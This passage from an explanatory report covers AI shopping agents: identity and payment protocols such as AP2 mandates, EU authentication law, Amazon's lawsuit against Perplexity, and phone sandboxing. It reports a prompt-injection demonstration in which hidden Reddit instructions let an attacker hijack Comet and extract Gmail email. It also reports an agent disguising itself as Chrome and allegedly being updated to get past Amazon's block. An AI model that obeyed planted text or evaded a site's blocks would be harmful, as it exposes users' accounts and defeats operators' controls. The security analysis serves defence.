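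A serious split would more likely come from governments. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are states, has planned three workshops on digital identity for people and AI agents. The OpenID Foundation spoke at the first, in Geneva, so the standards organizations are still in contact. If the US government promoted American formats as a national asset, China would have a reason to require different ones at home. The traveller's agent might then hold an approval that a US airline would accept but a Chinese airline's server couldn't.

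### Who can afford to take part

Submitting a draft to the IETF is free, but keeping up with other people's drafts takes a lot of time. An engineer who spent two hours on each of 70 drafts would need three and a half working weeks to read them once. Hardt's draft alone is 164 pages long. Most people who can keep up have employers that pay them to do it, and those employers tend to sell something the drafts would make more useful.

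AIMS gives the final decision to the authorization server, and two of its authors work for Okta and Ping Identity, which sell authorization servers. Its other authors work for Defakto Security, Zscaler, AWS and OpenAI. Rosenberg works for Five9, which sells call-centre software, and his draft solves a call centre's problem. Hardt works at Hellō, which runs a login service and could presumably run person servers. None of the three proposals has an author who works for an airline, a shop or a consumer organisation.

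The designs can still be good. People who build login systems know how those systems fail, and Hardt's rule that the consent page must mark the agent's own claims protects users more than it helps any seller. The authors' employers also have different interests. OpenAI would like its agents to get through, while a security company earns money by stopping some of them. Still, the gaps follow a pattern. AIMS specifies in detail how an agent proves its identity but not when a company may interrupt the agent, and a small agent company would probably have asked for a rule on that.

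Some of the same people also work in several of these bodies. Jeff Lombardo of AWS helped write both AIMS and the OpenID Foundation's white paper, and South thanks two other AIMS authors, Parecki and Nick Steele of OpenAI, for direct contributions to the white paper. WorkOS, another company that sells login software, paid for South's time to finish it. Defakto and the security company CrowdStrike joined the Foundation as corporate members in 2026. Atul Tulshibagwale of CrowdStrike sits on the Foundation's board and co-chairs its AuthZEN group. The overlap helps the bodies avoid contradicting each other, but also means that several apparently separate endorsements of an idea may come from the same few people.

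Newcomers can also start another group. In April 2026, five people backed a new community group on agent identity at the World Wide Web Consortium. According to the W3C (2026), the group is open to non-members and expects to coordinate with groups at the IETF and the OpenID Foundation. Each additional group gives outsiders a place to speak, but it also adds to the discussions that everyone else has to follow.

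Duplication has some value while nobody knows which design works. Hardt's person server and AIMS's authorization server give different parties control over approval, and it would be useful to see both in operation before the industry settles on one. Duplication becomes more of a burden once shops have to support several formats.

Platforms can move much faster than any of these bodies. Anthropic gave a week's notice of its change to Claude Code's defaults, while the OpenID Foundation needs 60 days for public review alone. The Foundation has a quicker option, the Implementer's Draft, a stable version that protects the companies using it from some patent and copyright claims. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Implementer’s Drafts of Two OpenID Federation Extensions* allows 45 days for review, followed by a two-week vote. The working group can correct the specification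 after companies have tried it. AIMS also saves time by reusing standards that many companies already run, so an airline could adopt much of it before the IETF publishes the final text.

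## Agent payments: card networks, technology companies and banking law

Payment protocols specify approvals more precisely than the identity drafts do, and even include a field for the traveller's $300 limit. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

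### Two signatures for one ticket

AP2 relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the airline what the traveller agreed to buy. A Payment Mandate shows her wallet, the card network and the airline's payment processor how much she agreed to pay, to whom and from which card.

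Suppose she is looking at her phone when the agent finds the $340 fare. The airline puts the flight, the price and its terms into a checkout file and signs it. The agent then prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. She reads the details there and approves them with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.

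Both mandates contain the same hash of the airline's signed file. Changing one digit of the price would change the hash, so nobody can attach her approval to another purchase.

Her wallet, which AP2 calls a credential provider, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase. The airline compares the Checkout Mandate with its current cart before it requests the money, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Ordinary code must perform all these checks, even if a company uses an AI model to handle the conversation. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt, including when they refuse.

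If the fare rises to $365 before she pays, the airline signs a new checkout file with a new hash. Her old approval no longer matches, so the airline must reject it, and the agent has to ask her again.

How much her signature proves depends on whose key produced it. In one version, a bank or another issuer gives her a digital credential, and she signs with a key attached to it. In the other, she approves on a screen run by the agent's maker, and the maker signs for her, so the airline has to trust the maker that she approved. AP2 requires the maker to prevent the agent from accessing the key, but the airline can't check that from the signature.

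### Buying while the traveller sleeps

To let the agent buy a ticket overnight, she signs "open" mandates that state her limits and name the agent's key. When the agent finds a fare, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and presents both sets. The agent can buy a $280 fare without waking her, but her wallet must refuse a $340 fare. The wallet can return an error that brings her back to approve the higher price herself. The airline can also require her confirmation.

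The $300 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, while the airline's mandate covers only permitted sellers and items. This protects her, because an airline that knew her ceiling could quote $299. The airline would still learn her ceiling if it acted as its own payment processor, which AP2 allows.

Some limits on an agent's purchases are harder to express than others. The item rule in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a list of product identifiers, so a traveller would have to list the flights she would accept. A limit such as "arrives before nine" needs a new type of rule. Anyone can define a new type, but a company that doesn't recognise it must treat the rule as failed. The large wallet providers will therefore have a lot of influence over which permissions people can give, whoever owns the specification.

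The price field also needs fixing. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and one example follows this by giving 20000 for a $200 limit, but another gives 100.50. A developer who copied that format could enter a $300 limit as 300.00, which would set it to $3.

A manipulated agent might also use one open mandate to buy two $290 tickets. AP2 forbids agents from doing this and has a budget rule for mandates that permit repeated purchases. But it allows wallets and networks to reject overlapping mandates without requiring them to, which is a weak safeguard for a protocol that treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

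### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of a model through text it reads, so they try to limit the damage. A malicious page could steer the agent to a bad flight, but a wallet that enforces a $300 limit would still block any payment above that amount.

Security researchers have concentrated on what happens before anyone signs a mandate. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of AP2's first version, found that a valid signature doesn't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one of the five ways a company might set up the protocol. They then demonstrated all eight, along with defences, on a system they built,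 because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed to test. It is therefore unknown how well a real wallet or shop would resist these attacks.

Other designs share this problem with Google's. Aviv and colleagues cite a comparison of protocols by Hu and Rong, who found that none fully secured both the authorisation of a purchase and accountability for its settlement.

### Three other protocols

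OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 to let people buy from shops without leaving ChatGPT. The customer confirms her order in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends her card details to a payment processor. The processor returns a token that works at one shop, up to a maximum amount, for a limited time. A charge above the maximum fails, as it would under AP2. But the customer signs nothing, so in a dispute the shop depends on OpenAI's record that she confirmed the order.

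Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals with an earlier stage of the purchase. Shops block automated visitors to keep out fraudsters and scrapers, and Mastercard says one of merchants' main difficulties is telling legitimate agents from malicious bots. Under Visa's protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop looks up the agent's key in a directory that Visa runs. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't prove that the customer agreed to $340.

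Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one record as proof of what she authorized. Each company sees only the parts it needs. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* points out that a customer's intent is clear when she taps a card but much less so when an agent acts on instructions from days earlier. The article also expresses doubt that one company's framework can become the industry's standard.

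| | What it gives the shop | Who decides which agents to accept | Who controls the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Proof of what the user approved | Each shop and wallet | FIDO Alliance, since April 2026 |
| ACP | A token limited by shop, amount and time | The processor that issues tokens, and the shop | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature that identifies the agent | Visa, for its directory | Visa |
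| Verifiable Intent | A record linking user, instructions and purchase | Mastercard, for agents on its own payment programme | Contributed to the FIDO Alliance |

Despite many announcements, agents have made few purchases so far. Visa, whose network handles more than 200 billion payments a year, said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of transactions through agents. In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from its original checkout in ChatGPT and let merchants use their own. Consumers are also wary. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

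### The card networks' place in the standards bodies

Google and Mastercard gave their specifications to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google said the transfer would keep AP2, its agent payments protocol, "platform-agnostic and community-led". Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, was more sceptical, noting that the transfer also keeps Google deeply embedded in the field.

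The working group that received both contributions has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, according to the FIDO Alliance. A parallel group on agent authentication has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. FIDO named neither ACP nor Visa's protocol as part of the initial foundation for its payments work, although OpenAI and Visa both have chairs in these groups.

Participation is open to FIDO members, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, whereas anyone can join an IETF mailing list. The group will evaluate and develop the two contributions, so the final standard could differ from both. An airline that builds on version 0.2 now may have to change its software later.

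The card networks also have their own standards body, EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* explains that EMVCo belongs to American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo published a draft framework for recording what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. Companies involved in a card payment could register, retrieve and update that record before, during and after the purchase. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and to mark payments that involve them.

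Adopting the draft is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes it as a technical consultation. It may still be influential, because banks and shops already build their card systems to EMVCo's specifications. EMVCo has also drafted a digital payment credential and opened it to public review until 23 July 2026. AP2's example of a user signing a purchase uses that type of credential, so the card networks' specification could determine how people sign approvals in a protocol Google designed.

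Digital Transactions (2026) reports that EMVCo is working with FIDO and the OpenID Foundation. Other efforts keep appearing alongside theirs:

- In August 2026, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other companies formed a group to standardise authorisation for agent payments, as reported by Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.
- In September, the two networks and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, announced common standards for verifying agents. Each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). The aim is to make the companies' protocols work together, writes McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.
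- In October, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. That prediction is plausible for protocols that do different jobs. For example, a shop could identify an agent through Visa's directory and check the customer's approval with AP2. The prediction is less plausible for two formats used to prove the same approval, since a small shop won't pay to support both for long.

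### Who pays for the wrong ticket

None of the four protocols determines who bears a loss. AP2 produces evidence and leaves the decision to the card networks, which can compare the signed checkout with the customer's complaint. Under ordinary card rules, the shop usually bears the cost of a fraudulent online purchase, but the customer's bank generally bears it if the bank confirmed her identity during the payment.

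Applying these rules and ordinary payment law to the traveller's ticket gives some likely results:

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| She approved $280 and the airline charged $340 | The charge doesn't match her mandate | The airline |
| Her wallet allowed $340 against a $300 limit | The purchase exceeded her authority | Her bank at first, which may then claim from the wallet |
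| The agent bought a $280 ticket for the wrong day | Every check passed | The traveller, unless the airline or the agent's maker refunds her |

Mandates help most when one of the companies has broken a limit. They may hurt the traveller when the agent misunderstood her, because the airline can produce her signature. She could claim against the agent's maker, but its terms of service may well exclude such losses.

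A cardholder's liability also depends on the type of card. US law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A debit-card customer who gives another person access to her account is generally liable for whatever that person spends until she tells her bank to stop it. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person is unsettled, and a signed mandate would make it easier for the bank to argue that she had given the agent access.

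In the EU, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank failed to require the authentication that the law prescribes, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. These refund rules don't cover a payment the customer authorised for a ticket she didn't want.

### The EU's two-factor rule

EU law has required strong customer authentication for payments since September 2019. The bank must check two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and it becomes void if either changes. This requirement is called dynamic linking.

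An AP2 purchase with the traveller present could fit this rule well. Her phone and fingerprint provide two authentication factors, and the signed mandate specifies the airline and the $340 amount. Her bank would still have to accept the wallet's authentication as its own.

An agent can't supply the authentication factors itself. If a customer gave it her banking password and let it read the codes her bank texts her, it might pass the technical check. But the password would no longer be something only she knows, and the bank could accuse her of failing to protect it.

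Overnight purchases are harder to fit under the rule because it requires a specific amount, and "up to $300" is a range. When the final price is unknown, the law lets a customer approve an exact sum for a business to block, as hotels do with deposits. A $300 hold for one named airline might qualify, but permission to buy from any of six airlines probably wouldn't. The law exempts payments under €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments that a bank's fraud model rates as low risk. Merchants can also start later payments themselves under an agreement that the customer authenticated once, but it is unclear whether this covers a purchase whose timing the customer's own agent chooses.

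EU authorities have given little guidance on agent payments. The European Commission proposed new payment rules in June 2023, before shopping agents were on the market, and the Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on them in November 2025. The Commission's proposal would let customers reclaim merchant-initiated payments for eight weeks, as they already can with direct debits. If agent purchases counted as merchant-initiated, shops would bear much more of the risk. EU supervisors have called only for "enhanced governance" of advanced AI models in finance, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Singapore's central bank, by contrast, has published a non-binding design for checking agents before they pay.

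The EU's digital identity wallet may supply part of the answer. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, see the wallet as a foundation for trust in agents. A government-certified wallet could show the traveller her mandate and sign it, so a bank wouldn't have to trust each agent's maker separately, but the wallet still wouldn't turn a price range into a specific amount.

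Two-factor approval seems to have reduced card fraud. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that fraud rates on card payments were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where two-factor approval may not be required. Some of that gap probably predates the requirement, since cross-border payments are riskier anyway. The two authorities also warned about criminals who trick customers into approving payments themselves. Like these customers, the user of a manipulated agent genuinely approves the wrong payment.

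The sales lost to abandoned purchases are harder to establish. In a 2019 study for Stripe, 451 Research forecast that European businesses could lose €57 billion in sales in the first year of the new checks. That figure is only a forecast, and Stripe sold software for handling the checks. Regulators then delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020 because many banks and shops weren't ready.

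A hypothetical example shows why shops worried. Suppose a shop sells €1 million a year online at a 10% margin and loses €2,000 to fraud. If the extra step prevents three-quarters of the fraud, the shop saves €1,500. It loses €1,000 in profit for every 1% of customers who abandon their purchases because of the step, so it is worse off if more than 1.5% do. A shop can easily lose money from a check that benefits its customers and their banks. Few shops would have adopted it voluntarily, which is a good argument for making it law.

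An open mandate might prevent some of these abandoned purchases, because the traveller authenticates when she gives the agent its task rather than at the checkout. But if her bank demands another confirmation at three in the morning, the agent has to wait and she may lose the fare.

### An old chokepoint and a new one

Visa and Mastercard controlled access to card payments long before AI agents existed. Their rules already determine which banks and merchants can take cards and how disputes are resolved. They extend that power when they decide what evidence is needed to show that an agent's purchase was valid.

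Deciding which agents shops should trust is a new power for card networks. Software that filled in a card form for its user never needed a network's permission to approach the shop. If shops come to reject agents that aren't in Visa's directory, Visa could cut an agent company off from all of them at once, much as Google cut off Entrust's certificates in Chrome. A small agent company probably couldn't persuade each shop to make an exception. Some large retailers refuse outside agents even with a network's signature.

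The networks could also learn more about customers. Today a card payment shows them the price the traveller paid, but a record of her instructions could also show that she would have paid $300 for a ticket that cost $280. AP2 limits this by letting the agent disclose only the rules that apply to a purchase, but those always include the price ceiling when the agent buys on its own. EMVCo's draft would let companies retrieve such records only with authorisation, so the final terms of access will matter a great deal.

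This power has limits. AP2 works with any payment method, including bank transfers and digital currencies, and a shop could offer a discount to agents that avoid cards. The networks also need popular agents as much as the agents need them, since a company with millions of users could steer purchases away from cards. Still, most online shoppers in the US and much of Europe already have a card on file, and a new payment method has to win over both shops and customers. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what the software may do.

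Technology companies could also hold that position. One company may fill several of AP2's roles, so Google could supply the agent, the wallet and the screen on which the traveller approves the fare. The specification's examples of a trusted surface include browsers and phone platforms, so a phone maker could control how she sees the $340 request even if Visa decides whether the agent making it may use her card.

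## Amazon v. Perplexity: can a website refuse an agent its user has approved?

Even if a customer approves a purchase and her bank accepts her signature, the shop may still refuse to deal with her agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up, tests whether US law backs that refusal. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to buy batteries, and it will search the store and place the order in her account.

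### How the dispute reached court

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using shopping agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the Comet Assistant out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get past it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and its lawyer sent a formal demand on 31 October (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

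Amazon sued four days later. It accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Both are anti-hacking laws that carry criminal penalties and let victims sue. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found that the Assistant probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and that the law required Amazon's.

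The injunction had little time to take effect. By 2 April the court had put it on hold after an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). At a June hearing, one of the three appeals judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old statute to AI (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026). The panel cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

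Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on what the judges believed about how Comet works.

### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel ruled on only the first requirement. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains the panel's reasoning.

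The panel began with *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither; in the panel's words, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The panel had to decide whether Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon directly. The panel concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

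The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If the Assistant's shopping were hacking, a customer who asked it to buy batteries might be guilty of helping to commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

This reasoning was harder to apply to the California law, which defines access more broadly, to include "causing input" to a computer. Perplexity's instructions do lead to clicks on Amazon's site. The panel said the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the customer.

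Amazon's lawyer made a good factual argument, telling the judges that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer couldn't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, calls this an accident of engineering, since Perplexity could run a smaller model on the customer's machine and the shopping would continue without the connection. It also acknowledges that browser makers can update their software remotely, so a company could closely control an agent that ran entirely on the customer's computer. Both points suggest that where the model runs is a poor guide to who controls the agent.

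### The older rule that required two permissions

The district judge had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a rival social network that used Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, to access their data. The Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook told Power to stop, Power needed permission from both the members and Facebook, because the members controlled their pages but Facebook stored the data on its servers.

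The Perplexity panel did not overrule that decision. It observed that the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had spent most of their analysis on authorization. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a member's machine, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

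The rule of two permissions may therefore still apply to an agent that runs in its maker's data centre. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer, and Meta's new assistant, Muse, uses one in Meta's cloud. The panel expressly left open whether an AI company could control its agent enough to count as entering the website's servers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers that keeping the user's device as the point of contact is less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA. The same request for batteries may therefore expose an agent's maker to a hacking claim if the agent runs in the maker's data centre, but probably won't if it runs on the customer's device.

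In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu proposes that an agent's right to access a website should depend on whose purposes it is serving. An agent company would have the same right of access as its customer, wherever the software runs, unless the website showed that the company had used a particular visit for its own purposes. Under this test, Perplexity's agent could buy the batteries for a customer but could not collect Amazon's prices during the same visit to build a product database for Perplexity.

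This approach follows the customer's instructions more closely than the panel's does. Its weakness is that Amazon sees the agent's requests but not the customer's instructions. Wu answers that Amazon could examine suspicious traffic on its own servers and sue to get the rest of the evidence. That may work for Amazon, but a small shop can rarely afford a lawsuit to learn what an agent was told to do.

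### What Amazon can still do

The panel wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under two statutes, based on early evidence. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

| Amazon's option | Who feels it | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law | The agent's maker | Likely to fail when the user's browser makes the contact; unsettled for agents in the cloud |
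| Contract or tort claim | The user or the agent's maker | Open |
| Closing accounts | The user | Amazon's terms allow it |
| Technical block | Anyone using the agent | Open, if Amazon can detect the agent |

Contract claims can be effective. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, was not hacking when it copied public pages from LinkedIn. But Ropes & Gray point out that the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

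Within weeks of the ruling, Amazon used its terms against Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon had asked Meta to exclude its store from the assistant, but Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The pop-up warned customers as well as Meta, since it reminded them that they had agreed to those conditions.

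Amazon has been shutting out other companies' software since at least the summer of 2025. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that Amazon added six AI crawlers to robots.txt, a public file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. In November, Amazon added the agent that ChatGPT uses to look up live information, according to Modern Retail (2025). These notices have no legal force of their own, and a crawler can ignore them, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. This makes them a much weaker measure than the pop-up that stopped Muse.

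### Why an agent might hide

Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves. The usual place to do so is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity's Comet browser sends the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon accuses Perplexity of passing off an agent as a human shopper.

Newer browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string too, because some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", left over from earlier rounds of the same problem. This explains why Comet presents itself as an ordinary browser, but not why Perplexity won't add a signal when the Assistant takes over from the customer.

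The likely explanation is that Amazon would use the signal to block it. Amazon said that a distinct string would let it keep the Assistant out. To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose an agent company earns $1 on each purchase, and a shop catches 40% of the agents that hide. For every 100 attempted purchases, hiding earns the company $60. Declaring itself earns $100 if the shop admits it and nothing if the shop blocks it, so declaring earns more on average only if the chance of admission is above 60%. If the shop could catch 90% of hidden agents, any chance above 10% would be enough. The calculation leaves out legal costs and lost reputation, which also favour declaring.

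To encourage agents to identify themselves, shops can therefore get better at detecting them or promise to admit those that meet published conditions. To detect Comet, Amazon's engineers analysed network traffic and browser data and built a digital "fingerprint" of it, according to a court filing that Wu cites. But Perplexity can alter the fingerprint by changing its software, and Amazon's engineers then have to start again.

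When agents hide that they are agents, it is nearly impossible for a shop to apply any standard to them as a group. Amazon might want a customer to confirm an agent's purchases above $200, or to suspend one version of an agent after researchers find a security flaw. It can do neither if the agent looks like a person using Chrome. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol would fix this by having agents sign their requests, but the signatures would also make it easier for shops to refuse them.

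### Amazon's case

Amazon's best argument is security. An agent in a logged-in account can see a customer's address and order history and can spend her money. Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions. The instructions let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from her Gmail. If something similar happened on Amazon, some customers would surely complain to Amazon first.

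Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. On this view, a shop should be able to choose its business partners, especially when it has to handle the returns. Two trade groups, Airlines for America and the National Retail Federation, filed briefs with the appeals court.

The appeals judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They called its evidence of security risk limited, and they thought customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant rather than Amazon for a poor product choice. Those findings concerned an emergency order, and Amazon can bring better evidence at trial.

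Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent shopping for batteries can ignore sponsored products and pick the cheapest suitable ones. Amazon would therefore have reason to keep out even a safe agent, though its security argument could still be right.

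Amazon's use of its own shopping software makes a blanket refusal of other companies' agents harder to defend. Its "Buy for Me" feature lets Amazon customers buy products from other retailers' websites, and some brands have complained that Amazon listed their products there without permission. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon also put its own assistant into the store's search bar by default in May 2026.

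### Perplexity's case

Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has broken into Amazon. Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

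Amazon's theory could apply to much more than agents. Educated Guesswork points out that, under this theory, a website could ban ad blockers in its terms and then sue any browser maker that built one in. The panel gave some weight to customers' freedom to choose their tools when it wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

Civil-liberties groups worried instead about researchers, who sometimes need automated tools to study what a platform shows people. A platform could stop such research if its objection were enough to make using those tools a crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed the ruling as a win for independent journalism and research as well as for users. Mozilla joined a separate brief for Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

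The argument from user choice assumes that the agent does what its user chose, and some users now dispute this. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that a suit had been filed over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. If it does not, a customer who switched it off would have refused the agent permission with no effect. That would be a failure of the user's approval layer, regardless of whether Amazon had consented.

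### When one purchase needs two approvals

The customer decides which agent may act for her and what it may spend, but Amazon decides which software may use its servers.

In practice, Amazon refuses all purchases by the agent. Even if a customer checks the exact batteries, price and seller before approving the order, Muse can't place it, though she could buy them herself on the same site. If Amazon's only concern were risky purchases, it could require extra confirmation for those and allow the rest, but it would need to know which requests came from agents. Neither side currently has much reason to move first, because agents hide to avoid being blocked and Amazon can cite their hiding as a reason to block them.

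Requiring the website's approval as well as the user's also makes it harder for agents to compare sellers. Suppose the traveller's agent is trying to search six airlines, and each admits 80% of agents, independently of the others. Only about 26% of agents could search all six. If the cheapest airline refused her agent, she would pay more, even if she never learned of the refusal.

The ruling could leave users worse off when an agent makes a mistake. Perplexity escaped the hacking claim, for now, because the customer, rather than Perplexity, accessed the store. If the Assistant orders 100 packs of batteries instead of one, Amazon may use the same reasoning to argue that the customer placed the order. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity would be liable in such a case, and the law firm Bristows warns that customers may have very little recourse under their contracts with AI suppliers.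 Amazon could also hold customers responsible under its terms for using an agent at all. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue users directly. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant.

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit any agent, though Congress could impose that duty, as the AI AGENT Act proposes. Amazon may also admit some agents by agreement. It has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in future, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Meta, which already does business with Amazon and has a large audience, is better placed to negotiate than a start-up, even if the start-up's agent is safer.

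## Operating systems that decide what agents may do: Apple, Google, Microsoft and China's phone makers

Amazon can keep an agent out of its own store, but the maker of a phone's operating system can keep that agent out of every app on the phone, because apps rely on the operating system to draw their screens, receive taps and keep running.

### How a phone confines an agent

Phones keep apps apart by sandboxing them. Apple (2026) described this to the European Commission as putting each app in a sealed compartment, where it can't see or control any other app. An attacker who takes over a game gets the game's data but not the banking app's. An agent is usually an app too, so sandboxing also separates it from the apps its user wants it to operate.

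Suppose the traveller installs an agent to rebook her flight, and her airline sells changes only through its app. The agent has to read the new meeting time in her email and the $340 fare in the airline's app, press buttons in that app, and keep working after she locks the phone. The operating system controls whether the agent can do each of these things, and blocking even one can make the agent useless. For example, if the system suspends the agent whenever she opens another app, the agent may stop after choosing a seat but before paying for it.

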